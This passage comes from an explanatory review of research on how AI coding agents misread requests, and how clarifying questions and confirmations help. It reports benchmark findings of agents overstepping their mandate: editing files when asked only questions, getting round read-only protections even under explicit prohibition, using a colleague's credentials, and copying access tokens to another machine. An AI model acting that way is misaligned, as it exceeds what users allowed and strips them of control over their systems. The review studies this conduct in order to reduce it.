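In the 500 scenarios, the harness made an even bigger difference than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 triggered a trap in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands stops to ask before continuing, which the researchers say explains its low rates. It also completed slightly more tasks than the others, although the researchers excluded its runs that timed out. The four products differ in many other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap. But one model's rate varied so much that it makes little sense to give a model's rate without naming the harness.

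In Claude Code, Sonnet also triggered traps more than twice as often as either of the other two models. The counts may be somewhat too high. A person reviewed 50 of the runs and found that the automatic rules had caught every real case, but that about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

The rates include some triggered traps that were not misunderstandings. An agent that deletes the credentials may have thought the user wanted them gone, or may never have considered whether the user did.

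### Real sessions with an invented continuation

Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In audits published in November 2026, Lim and Neo tried to avoid this by starting from real work. They took 100 sessions from a public collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents, and cut each one off partway through. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash then continued each session, writing the user's messages and simulated results for the agent's commands. Lim and Neo tested three agents, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in three situations per session, for a total of 900 audits.

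The continuations seem to have been convincing. A judge model compared 90 of them with other real sessions and picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the real sessions they continued 43% of the time, and scenarios invented from scratch 29% of the time. The agent never said outright that it was in a test in any of the 900 audits, though it voiced some suspicion in five.

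One of the three situations tests misunderstanding directly. The user asks only "how" and "why" questions, such as why some code is slow, and never requests a change. The user therefore wants no files changed, and any edit by the agent is overreach. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When one user asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek built it and replied that it was fully feasible.

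Reading a question as a request is understandable, since people who ask "Can you close the window?" usually want it closed. In one session, Kimi wrote in its reasoning that the user's message was a question but "might be inviting a solution", and then edited the file. It had noticed both readings and could have asked the user which was right.

The figures for this situation also depend on what counts as a change. A person checked ten of the judge model's verdicts and agreed with seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documentation, which the person did not count as a change. Weighted to all 300 audits of this kind, the judge's precision is 0.55, which would reduce Kimi's 31 sessions to about 17. Lim and Neo reject this correction because their definition covers any file edited while answering. That definition seems reasonable for a user who asked a question and wanted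 no edits, although changing a comment is much less serious than changing code.

The rates in the other two situations were very different. When the user's login details had stopped working and a colleague's were in a nearby file, agents used the colleague's in one to six sessions out of 100. That may be too low, since in some sessions the agent never came across the colleague's details. When a file the agent needed to edit was read-only, the agent got round the protection in 87 to 94 sessions out of 100. A read-only file can be a deliberate safeguard or a fault, and the agents usually treated it as a fault. With the explicit prohibition mentioned earlier, Kimi K3 still got round the protection in 13 sessions, while the other two models never did.

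The same three models thus had rates from 1% to 94%, depending on the test situation. Most of the lapses were minor. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how far the agent exceeded its mandate and how much that mattered, the models' average scores ranged from 1.38 to 1.53, and about seven in ten audits received the lowest score.

### From test results to everyday use

None of these percentages is the chance that an agent will misunderstand its next request, because everyday requests are a different mixture from the ones studied. The formula from the survey experiment shows how much that can matter. Suppose a developer names the target exactly in nine requests out of ten and is as vague as UnderspecBench's vaguest level in the tenth. With the benchmark's own rates, about 15% of the agent's actions would hit a wrong target. If she were vague half the time, the figure for the same agent would be about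 39%.

The tests also leave out much of what prevents mistakes in practice. A user may notice that the agent is about to use the wrong folder and interrupt it. A harness may require the user's permission, or a file of conventions may define what "old" means in the project. The Overeager-Bench scenarios are also built around a trap, whereas a real folder may contain nothing anyone would miss.

Reports of real incidents can't supply the missing rate either. A collection of 290 reports of file damage doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong, and a survey of 203 developers can include only what they noticed. The companies that run agents have better records. Lim and Neo cite an OpenAI report, based on monitoring of the company's internal use, that says GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart a job the user had only asked it to keep alive. Such records come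 from real work and cover newer models than the benchmarks do, but outsiders can't examine them.

A proper estimate of how often agents misunderstand instructions would need a random sample of ordinary sessions and, for each action, the user's statement of which objects they had wanted the agent to change. These statements would be hard to collect. Many users couldn't list the objects before the action, and afterwards they may accept whatever the agent did because it looks reasonable or because they never knew about something it deleted, such as a branch.

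## Repair and clarifying questions

People misunderstand each other too, but they fix many of these misunderstandings as they talk, which researchers call repair. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, chose that word over "correction" because speakers also repair things that weren't mistakes, for example when they search for a name. The word or phrase that causes the difficulty is called the trouble source, such as "old" in the developer's request to delete the old branches.

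One person can start a repair and another can complete it. In one recorded conversation, a student says they get home by "one ten" on certain days. The listener asks "One ten?" and the student changes it to two o'clock, because one ten is when the class ends. When a listener queries something, the speaker usually completes the repair, as happened here. An agent is in the listener's position. It can point out that "old" is unclear, but only the developer can say what she meant.

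Schegloff and colleagues also found that the chances to start a repair come in a regular order. The speaker has the first chance, while still talking or just after finishing. The listener can then query something in the next turn, and the speaker gets another chance after hearing the response. Nearly all repairs begin within these three turns. Listeners often pause before querying, which gives speakers time to correct themselves. An agent that starts work as soon as a message arrives gives the developer no time to do this.

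### Trouble that the listener doesn't notice

A listener can only ask about a problem they have noticed. *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings* (Hirst, McRoy and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In non-understanding, the listener knows they can't settle on one complete interpretation, either because none fits or because several do. In misunderstanding, the listener settles on an interpretation the speaker didn't mean and believes, at least at first, that it is right.

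If the agent sees that "old" could mean merged or idle and can't choose, it has a reason to ask. In the original case, it took "old" to mean idle for three months and wasn't unsure, so an instruction to "ask if you are unsure" would not have helped. People in a conversation also presume that they have understood unless they detect something unusual, as McRoy and Hirst describe in *The Repair of Speech Act Misunderstandings by Abductive Inference*.

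A misunderstanding usually comes to light when one person's response surprises the other. In another of the 1977 recordings, a woman called Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open. The other person starts pointing some out, and Annie says she means on the roads, not on the shelters. She found out that they had different objects in mind only from the answer. Her correction is a third-position repair, which according to *Third turn repair* is the most common kind to begin after the listener's turn. Schegloff, in *Repair after Next Turn*, calls repair at this stage the last defence of shared understanding that the structure of conversation provides.

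Annie's misunderstanding produced one useless answer, which she could ignore. If the agent responds by deleting branches, the developer's correction can start a recovery but can't prevent the loss. This kind of repair protects the developer only if the agent's first response is something harmless that she can object to.

The listener may also discover the mistake. Suppose the developer later asks the agent to open a pull request from a branch the agent has just deleted. Her request makes little sense unless the agent misread "old", so the agent has reason to reinterpret her earlier message. This repair comes even later, and McRoy and Hirst call it fourth-turn repair.

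### Three ways to ask

When listeners notice a problem, they query it in much the same ways across languages. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied 48.5 hours of informal conversation among family and friends in 12 languages from eight language families. They counted 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled trouble, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Three formats accounted for 92% of the cases in each language on average.

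| Format | In conversation | From the agent | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | "What do you mean?" | The whole request again, perhaps reworded |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | "Old in what sense?" | The missing standard |
| Restricted offer (an offered interpretation) | "She had a boy?" | "Do you mean branches with no commit in three months?" | Yes, or a correction |

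The count includes trouble with hearing as well as meaning, and it leaves out misunderstandings the listener didn't notice. It measures how readily people ask when something seems wrong, not how often they have understood.

When people ask for clarification, they tend to make the request as specific as they can. An open request such as "Huh?" is the easiest for the listener to make, but it leaves the speaker to work out what went wrong. Dingemanse and colleagues estimate that the chance of a listener using an open request is 39% under ordinary conditions, 78% when noise interferes, and 76% when the listener is busy with something else. An agent reading a typed message faces neither problem, so it should rarely need to ask "What do you mean?"

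Offers are even more common when people have to identify particular things. *The multimodal nature of communicative efficiency in social interaction* reports an experiment with 3D objects that had no conventional names, in which 83.3% of the queries were restricted offers, 10.3% were restricted requests and 6.3% were open requests. An agent has the same reason to prefer offers. "Old in what sense?" shows the developer only that the agent has noticed an ambiguity, while the offer in the table also shows which reading the agent has in mind.

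But someone can accept an offer and still mean something else. Hirst and colleagues quote a recorded conversation in which one person asks, "What's that weird creature over there?" The other asks, "In the corner?" and, when the first says yes, explains that it is a fern. The first speaker had meant the thing to the left of the fern, which was a television aerial. "In the corner" described both objects, so the yes didn't show which one the speaker meant. An agent that asked the developer, "Do you mean the ones nobody needs any more?" would have the same problem, because the developer would agree whichever branches the agent had chosen. "Merged, or idle for three months?" works better because the two answers identify different branches.

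### How often language models ask

Early chat models hardly ever asked clarifying questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations from emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade people to donate. For each message from the human supporter, teacher or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write one from the same point in the conversation. They counted three kinds of grounding act: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. These were on average 77.5% less likely in the model's messages than in the human ones. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for the model. In the emotional support conversations, human supporters did so in 3.1% of their messages and the model never did.

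A prompt intended to fix this raised the model's rate of follow-up questions in the emotional support conversations from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above the human rate of 27.9%, but clarifying questions reached only 1.2%. Shaikh and colleagues attribute part of the gap to preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. The evidence for this is weak for clarifying questions. One version of the model Mistral asked them in 0.5% of messages before this training and another in 0.9% after it, and the margins of error overlap.

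*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) later analysed logs of real use from ChatGPT users and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The models clarified in 2% of their turns and users in 6%, so the paper's headline figure is that models clarify a third as often as people. But this compares assistants with users, who have different roles. In a third set of conversations, the person playing the assistant also clarified in only 2% of turns.

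Model assistants also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant. Users corrected a model's misunderstanding in 18% of their turns and a human assistant's in 3%. The kinds of task differed too, which may explain some of the gap. Failures tended to follow one another. In the ChatGPT logs, the chance that a user was trying to fix a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% if they had been trying to fix one in their previous message.

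They used the same logs to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages. Some are clear enough to answer directly, and others, such as "I need to remove a heart", call for a question. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly went ahead with 96% of the clear messages but took suitable initiative on only 2.2% of the rest.

The 2.2% figure makes the models look worse than they were. A trained model, rather than a person, predicted which messages needed a question from how users had carried on the conversation. In general, its predictions were only modestly better than chance (0.61, where guessing scores 0.5). The benchmark uses its most confident predictions, but these include "What causes tailbone pain?", which a model can usefully answer straight away.

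Newer measurements vary more. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that support a user's control, including asking when a request lacks crucial information. Support was low to moderate overall and didn't rise consistently with a model's ability. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that an experienced user may know a request is vague and prefer a good guess to a delay. That preference makes sense for a draft email, which the user can throw away, but much less sense for a deletion. In UnderspecBench, where agents could do damage, the rate of asking ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%, so an overall figure of 2% no longer describes how often agents ask.

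### Deciding whether to ask

An agent needs a way to tell when a request is too vague to act on. Many methods have it report a single confidence score before each action, but one score can't separate doubt about what the action will do from doubt about what the user meant. For example, the agent may be almost certain that its Git command will delete 20 branches but have little idea whether they are the right 20.

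Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, splits the score in two. At each step, the agent reports:

- request uncertainty, *u*, which is 0 if the goal has exactly one correct reading, 0.5 if at least one detail is open, and 1 if critical details are missing;
- action confidence, *c*, which is how likely the chosen action is to help, given the agent's current reading of the goal.

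If *u* is at least 0.5, the agent must ask instead of acting. It reports *u* before choosing an action so that it considers the request first. For "delete the old branches", a careful agent might report a *u* of 0.5 and a *c* of 0.95, so it would ask. The method uses only the prompt and doesn't require retraining or access to the model's internals.

To test it, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two existing benchmarks, one of online shopping and one of simulated household chores. A chore might become "put a mug somewhere". When an agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full instruction and carried on. The main measure was F1, which combines precision (here, the share of the agent's questions that came on vague tasks) with recall (the share of vague tasks on which it asked):

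F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaged over five models, the split score raised F1 on the household tasks by 73% over a plain confidence score, and by 36% over a version that also kept earlier scores in the agent's context. The absolute F1 scores are less impressive, averaging 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping. Because half the tasks were vague, an agent that asked every time would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. The new method did avoid many needless questions on the household tasks, where its decision whether to ask was right about 68% of the time. On shopping it was right about 49% of the time, no better than chance.

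GPT-5.1 asked questions on only a tenth of the vague shopping tasks, and most of its questions were about tasks that had lost no details. Ordinary shopping requests leave a lot open, so the two kinds of task may have been hard to tell apart. The extra scoring also seems to have distracted the agents a little. Across all the benchmarks, the average share of tasks they completed fell from 28.6% with the plain score to 27.0%.

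The method depends on the agent noticing the gap, so it mainly prompts questions in cases of non-understanding. Looking for missing details may also expose some misunderstandings, for example if the agent realises that "old" has a second meaning it hadn't considered. But an agent that still sees only one meaning will report a *u* of 0 and delete the branches. The threshold is also the same for every action. A harness could lower it for deletions from a shared server and raise it for actions that are easy to undo.

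After asking a clarifying question, an agent also has to wait for the answer before acting. In *COCORELI*, Bhar, Naim and colleagues (2026) gave systems instructions for placing nuts, screws and bolts on a grid, with some details missing. One comparison system spotted the gap 98.5% of the time and asked about it, but still made up missing parts at a rate of 97.5% and missing locations at 78.2%. Their own system blocks execution until it has every required detail, and it made up no details. A simpler agent that alternates between reasoning and acting made them up at rates of 3% or less. The blocking rule needs a list of required details, which is easy to write for a bolt (type, colour and location) but much harder for a request like "clean up".

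### Looking up the answer

The agent can sometimes resolve a doubt without asking anyone. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before every action that changes something. A second model pauses the agent and reads the proposed action, the user's request and everything the agent has seen so far. It retrieves relevant facts the agent may have overlooked and looks up missing ones with read-only calls. Then it either approves the action or blocks it and shows the agent the conflicting evidence.

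In one example, a user asks an agent to order the items on a checklist they received by email. The shopping cart already holds three other items, so an agent that just places the order also buys those. Looking in the cart first would prevent this overreach. In another example, a user wants a payment card deleted from several apps. The agent deletes it from one and assumes no other app stores it, which leads to an omission.

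Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated email, calendar, shopping and other everyday apps. In 11 runs, the agent had never looked up a fact it needed, and in another ten it had seen the fact but acted against it. With ACCORD, GPT-5-mini completed 62.6% of the harder AppWorld tasks, up from 42.0%, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 10.8 percentage points. New evidence seems to matter, since GPT-5-mini's success on the easier tasks fell from 63.7% to 60.1% when it only reviewed and revised its own proposed actions.

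A look-up can settle facts, but not what the person wanted. The agent can find out which branches are merged and which are idle, but the repository doesn't show which of these the person meant by "old". AppWorld's tasks have a correct outcome fixed in advance, which the agent can usually work out from the apps. The gains would probably be smaller for requests whose answer only the person knows.

The boundary isn't completely sharp, because people sometimes write their wishes down. A file of project conventions might define "old" according to what its author wanted at the time. Looking around can also help an agent that has misunderstood without noticing. Suppose it is sure that "old" means idle, then finds a colleague's unfinished work on eight of the branches. Unusual findings like this make people doubt their first reading. The agent can then ask a better question than "Old in what sense?",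 because it knows which branches the answer affects.

### What people do after answering a question

Even a good question can have an unwanted effect on the person who answers it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people. Each participant used an AI assistant for three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, renting an apartment or planning a trip to New York. The assistant asked half the participants two clarifying questions before it answered, and answered the rest straight away.

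Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference that the participant hadn't stated. For a smart lock, the requirement was installation within a week, and the preference was whether to install it oneself or have someone else do it. The researchers prepared all the answers in advance. Each participant got one correct answer and two that each broke one requirement but still respected any preference the participant had given. For example, if a participant wanted to install the lock themselves, the assistant might recommend one suited to that but with delivery in two weeks. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout, so participants could find every fault by checking the answers against them.

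| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers where the participant named the fault | 38% | 30% |

The last difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that people found fewer faults after answering questions. It does show that they spent less time looking and accepted more answers, both correct and faulty. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty answers was about the same in both groups, at 22 points without questions and 24 with them. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept answers without making them clearly worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones.

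People who had answered questions also accepted a faulty answer more often when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was in the part it hadn't asked about (43%). They named the fault in 23% of cases when it was in a part they had been asked about and 37% when it wasn't, a significant difference. For example, someone who had just discussed installing the lock was less likely to object to its delivery date.

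Zheng and colleagues suggest two main explanations. When people answer a question and see their answer reflected, that part of the decision may feel settled, much as an exchange in conversation establishes that two people have understood each other. Or people may look less closely at text that fits a preference they have just stated. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Participants who answered questions felt that the assistant understood their requirements better (5.4 out of 7, against 4.9) and felt less need to double-check (5.1 against 5.7), but their general trust in the assistant was no different.

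These results don't mean that an agent should stop asking questions. The researchers gave both groups the same number of faulty answers, whereas a useful question should reduce that number. People accepted 39% of faulty answers without questions and 52% with them. At those rates, questions must prevent more than a quarter of the faults before people accept fewer faulty answers overall (0.39 / 0.52 = 0.75). A question that settles whether "old" means merged could easily do that, but one about a minor detail might not.

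These were consumer decisions with nothing at stake, since nobody actually bought a lock or rented an apartment. A developer who could lose her colleagues' work has more reason to read carefully, but she may also answer such questions many times a day, which could make her less careful. The experiment doesn't show which would matter more.

If the effect carries over, the developer is most likely to miss a fault in the part of the task she has just discussed. Suppose the agent asks what "old" means, she answers "merged", and the agent then writes a filter that also selects unmerged branches. Zheng and colleagues propose that a system run extra checks on the parts of its answer that it asked about, although they didn't test this. Here the harness could apply Git's merge test to every branch in the agent's set before deleting anything. That would catch the eight unmerged branches even if she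 didn't, though it would also flag any squash-merged branch.

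## Confirmation dialogues

An agent that is sure of its interpretation has no reason to ask a clarifying question, even when the interpretation is wrong. In a confirmation, the agent tells the person its interpretation and lets them correct it, whether or not it has doubts. The same question can be either one. If a person mentions "old" branches, "Do you mean branches with no commit in three months?" is a clarifying question when the agent can't choose between two meanings of "old", and a confirmation when it has considered only one.

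A harness can require confirmation before every deletion on a shared server. This could expose a misunderstanding that neither the person nor the agent suspects, if the confirmation includes something the person would object to.

### What the question has to contain

Suppose the agent has selected its 20 branches and asks, "Delete the old branches?" The developer says yes, because that is what she requested. She would also have said yes if the agent had selected the right 14, or all 60, so her answer doesn't confirm that the agent selected the right branches.

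Now suppose the agent asks, "Delete 20 branches with no commits for 90 days, including unmerged ones?" The developer meant merged branches, so "including unmerged ones" contradicts her request as she meant it. She can see from "no commits for 90 days" how the agent chose the branches. The count of 20 may also help if she knows roughly how many branches her colleagues have merged.

The earlier symbols show how much her "yes" is worth. Let *p* be the chance that the agent has the wrong set and *d* the chance that the confirmation exposes the error. If she always accepts a correct set, the chance that the set is wrong after she says yes is:

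*p* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *p* × *d*)

If *p* is 10% and a question exposes 90% of errors, the risk after the person agrees is about 1.1%. "Delete the old branches?" exposes no errors (*d* = 0), so the risk stays at 10%.

Even the longer question leaves out whether the branches are on the server or on her laptop, which three more words would fix. It also leaves out the two merged branches that the agent would keep. She could work out from the 90-day rule that recently updated branches would stay, but nothing in the question prompts her to think about them. Because a confirmation describes what the agent will change, it is better for catching objects the agent has wrongly included than ones it has wrongly left out.

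The wording should also come from the command's actual matches, not from the agent's intentions, or a faulty filter will go unnoticed.

*The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) gives an example of a confirmation question whose wording comes from the pending action. A user named Don wants to copy two files into a directory named "public", but he has forgotten to create it. The computer copies the first file to a new file called "public", then overwrites that with the second. Both commands are legal, so the computer has no error to report. Later versions of DOS would have asked, "Overwrite file: public?" before the second copy. Don would have learned from "overwrite" that he was about to destroy something, and from "file" that "public" wasn't a directory. He had used neither word in his commands. Both described what the computer was about to do, so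 he could have compared them with what he wanted.

New words only help if the person understands them. A developer who doesn't know what "unmerged" means would learn more from "including eight with work that isn't in the main branch".

### When to give feedback

Much of the research on confirmation comes from the 1990s and 2000s, when people began using telephone systems that often misrecognized their speech. Typed requests don't need speech recognition, so the error rates from those systems don't apply to an agent that reads them. But people may still respond to a wrong confirmation in the same ways.

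In 1995, Susan Brennan and Eric Hulteen described eight states that a voice-controlled system can be in after someone gives it a command. The middle column below shows the feedback Brennan suggests for a request to read email, and the right-hand column applies the states to the branches.

| State | Feedback on the email request | The agent and the branches |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not attending | None | The session is closed |
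| 1. Attending | "I'm listening" | The session is ready for a message |
| 2. Receiving | "I heard something" | The message appears in the session |
| 3. Recognising | "I heard you say Read email messages" | "You asked me to delete the old branches" |
| 4. Interpreting | "Do you want me to Read email messages?" | "Do you want me to delete branches with no commits for 90 days?" |
| 5. Intending | "OK, I'll Read email messages" | "I'm about to delete these 20 branches from the server" |
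| 6. Acting | The system reads the messages aloud | The agent runs the deletion |
| 7. Reporting | "That's all" | "I deleted 20 branches" |

Giving feedback at every state would be tedious. Brennan and Hulteen proposed that a system report the first state it can't complete and ask for confirmation before carrying out a risky command. If the system hears "Read email messages" as "Delete email messages", announcing what it heard may not give the user time to interrupt. Asking "Do you want to delete email messages?" gives the user that time because the system waits for an answer.

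They place this question at state 4, after the system has interpreted the request but before it has chosen a command. That works for email, where the interpretation almost determines the command. With the branches, the agent can make a mistake between states 4 and 5, when it turns "merged" into a filter, so it is safer to ask at state 5, once the agent knows exactly which branches its command will delete.

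They also wanted feedback to depend on how the conversation had gone. A system that had understood a user well so far could stop repeating commands and just report results, such as "You have five new email messages". This works for mishearing, which users usually notice at once, but less well for an agent, because a lack of corrections may only mean that the developer hasn't yet noticed that a branch is missing. In the proposal, the likely harm from a misunderstanding is a separate factor, so the system could still ask for confirmation before a deletion, even after a long run of successes.

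### Explicit and implicit confirmation

In an explicit confirmation, the agent asks only whether its interpretation is right, as in "Shall I delete these 20 branches from the server?" In an implicit confirmation, the agent includes its interpretation in the next step, usually another question. "Should I also delete your local copies of the 20 idle branches?" is implicit because it assumes these are the right branches and asks about the local copies.

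*Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) describes a trade-off between explicit and implicit confirmation. Explicit confirmation takes an extra turn, which may annoy users. Implicit confirmation saves the turn, but an error confuses people, because they have to reject an assumption in the question and perhaps answer the question as well. In one of the paper's examples, a man calling a Dutch train timetable system asked to travel from Eindhoven to Reuver. The system replied, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" He repeated his request with a time added, and the system's next question gave his destination as Utrecht.

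The study covered 120 such calls, made by 20 people using two systems. It analyzed 443 confirmations and the users' replies, excluding 44 exchanges that were hard to interpret. The information was wrong in 116 of the 327 explicit confirmations and 29 of the 116 implicit ones.

| Replies | Explicit, information right | Explicit, information wrong | Implicit, information right | Implicit, information wrong |
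|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Contained "no" or similar | 0% | 56.6% | 0% | 15.4% |
| Contained "yes" or similar | 92.8% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Corrected some information | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 92.3% |

Many people corrected the system without saying "no", even when it had asked a yes-or-no question. Some said "yes" to the part that was right and then corrected the rest, as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel". A developer might answer "yes, but keep anything unmerged". An agent that acts on the "yes" alone will delete all eight branches, and a permission prompt with only "allow" and "refuse" doesn't let her add the correction.

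These figures don't measure how often users accepted wrong information, because the 44 exchanges left out include those cases.

Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, counted uncorrected errors in data from 449 sessions with RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. RoomLine confirmed details explicitly ("Did you say 10 a.m.?") and implicitly ("starting at 2 p.m. ... until what time?"). It also mentioned details in passing, for example when it said how many rooms it had found for Monday between two and four. Bohus calls this unplanned implicit confirmation.

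| Form | Confirmations | Value was wrong | Wrong values the user didn't correct in the next turn | Share wrong when the user corrected nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1,438 | 279 (19%) | 29 (10%) | 2% |
| Implicit | 783 | 229 (29%) | 118 (52%) | 18% |
| Mentioned in passing | 3,182 | 457 (14%) | 319 (70%) | 11% |

The last column, calculated from his counts, is the most relevant to whether a system should go ahead. The value was wrong about one time in 40 when users did not correct an explicit confirmation, but more than one time in six when they did not correct an implicit one. Yet RoomLine generally treated a reply with no sign of a correction as agreement, and raised its confidence in the value to 0.95.

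The comparison is imperfect because RoomLine usually chose the form of confirmation according to its confidence, chose at random only a fifth of the time, and never confirmed some kinds of information implicitly. Still, the gap between 10% and 52% is large, and a plausible reason for it is that people answer the question they are asked.

Many users who said nothing were being sensible. If RoomLine wrongly recorded that someone wanted a whiteboard, they could ignore the error and still book a suitable room. Users returned to 49 of the 118 errors later in the call, and 47 of those mattered to the booking. They never corrected 14 errors that mattered.

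RoomLine callers could wait to correct a mistake because the system had not yet booked anything. If an agent says "Deleting the 20 idle branches now" and starts at once, the developer can't rely on correcting it later. This is also an implicit confirmation, but the agent builds its interpretation into an action instead of a question. That is reasonable when the next step is harmless, such as listing the branches, but the agent should stop and wait for a reply before deleting them.

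Two Italian studies from the 1990s give similar evidence. *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* describes a call in which the system had the wrong departure city and included it in a question about something else. The caller answered that question, and the error was discovered only when the system asked directly about the departure. *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System* compares two systems, one of which confirmed implicitly while asking its next question. That system coped less well with recognition errors than the other, and both it and its callers spent more turns on repairs.

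Krahmer and colleagues suggest starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit when the user's replies show signs of trouble. In their data, a program that combined several such signs was right 97% of the time about whether the system had made an error, compared with 68% for always guessing that it hadn't. People had labelled the signs by hand, so a working system would do worse. In *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) trained a model to revise the system's confidence after each reply, and the model did better than the fixed rules most systems used. But both methods need replies that show signs of trouble, and if the developer doesn't know that the agent misread "old", her replies will look normal.

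### One step or a whole plan

The agent could confirm each deletion separately or describe the whole cleanup and ask once. With 20 branches, separate questions would show the developer every name, but she would have to answer 20 times, and people who approve many requests tend to read them less carefully. A single question is quicker, but it has to cover the branches, their location and the operation.

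A single question also makes correction clumsy if the only possible answers are yes and no. Near the end of the call about Reuver, the system had the right departure station, day and time but the wrong destination, and it asked about all four together. The caller said no and repeated the correct details. Because the "no" didn't identify which part was wrong, the system threw everything away and asked again where he wanted to travel from and to.

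A developer who refuses the agent's plan may likewise be objecting to the 90 days, to the server or to deletion as such. The agent will do better if it lays out the plan in parts that she can change separately, for example:

- which branches: no commits for 90 days, merged or not;
- where: the shared server;
- what happens to them: deletion.

She can then change "merged or not" to "merged only" and remove the 90 days. The agent would have to select the branches again and confirm the new set, because the number in its first question no longer applies.

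### Restating the scope

Someone can say yes without reading the question, but editing a description or filling in a blank takes more thought. In *Grounding with Structure*, Do, Brachman and colleagues (2024) at IBM tested several ways for people and a system to work out a description together. They recruited 80 people with little programming experience and gave them up to ten minutes for each of two tasks. In one task, the program had to respond to a new problem report in one business application by searching for related channels in a second and updating every task in a third. Participants saw the goal as a diagram and had to describe it in words that made the system build the right program.

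Each participant used one of four interfaces, with 20 people in each group:

- In the control version, they wrote a full sentence, saw the resulting program as a diagram with the recognised words highlighted, and revised their own sentence.
- In the basic grounding version, they could start with just the names of the applications. The system built a program and translated it back into a sentence, which they could edit.
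- In the multiple version, the system offered two such sentences.
- In the structured version, it offered one sentence as a template with blanks for the event, the applications and the actions.

| Interface | Tasks completed | Average turns per task | Mental load (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 6.5 | 15.2 |
| Basic grounding | 35% | 7.6 | 13.8 |
| Multiple | 35% | 7.0 | 14.3 |
| Structured | 63% | 4.5 | 10.0 |

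Only the structured version clearly beat the control. The rise from 23% to 35% could be chance, so the experiment is little evidence that translating the program back into a sentence is enough by itself. A second sentence didn't help either. When people edited the system's suggestions, the result was closer to the first sentence 83% of the time.

The template may have worked because it showed people which details the system needed. An agent could offer the developer a similar template: "Delete branches that are [idle for 90 days] on [the server], except [none]." The last field prompts her to think about exceptions, which a yes-or-no question doesn't. If she changes the first field to "merged", the agent learns what she meant by "old", even if it hadn't noticed that the word was ambiguous.

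This application goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The experiment didn't test a template without restatement, so we can't tell how much each contributed. IBM's system also used older language processing that depended on particular keywords, and a template probably helps less with a language model that accepts almost any phrasing. Finally, the participants knew exactly what they wanted because they had a diagram of it, while the developer has no diagram of her 14 branches.

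### Read-back where errors cost lives

In some jobs, people routinely confirm instructions. When an air traffic controller tells a pilot to fly a certain heading, the pilot repeats it, which is called a read-back, and the controller listens for mistakes. In the developer's case, the agent would repeat the instruction, and she would have to check it for mistakes.

*An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) examined 48 hours of recordings from eight US facilities that guide aircraft towards and away from airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) examined recordings from ten control towers.

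| | Approach control | Towers |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers' messages | 9,409 | 8,444 |
| Incorrect read-backs | 81 | 19 |
| Incorrect read-backs the controller didn't correct | 32 (40%) | 7 (37%) |

Pilots reading back instructions made mistakes in fewer than 1% of cases, but controllers let well over a third of those mistakes pass, even though they were trained and knew to listen for errors. In one case, a controller told a pilot to fly a heading of 310 and slow to 210 knots. The pilot read back a speed of 310 and a heading of 210, and the controller didn't notice. Cardosi and colleagues point out that people tend to hear what they expect to hear. Controllers missed 16 of 29 errors in headings but only 3 of 14 in altitudes, perhaps because they routinely assign the same altitudes and so notice an unusual one.

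Longer instructions led to more errors in approach control, where messages with four or more pieces of information accounted for 26% of the read-backs but 51% of the errors. Length made little difference in the towers. An agent that puts a whole plan into one confirmation may face a similar problem, although the developer can reread it.

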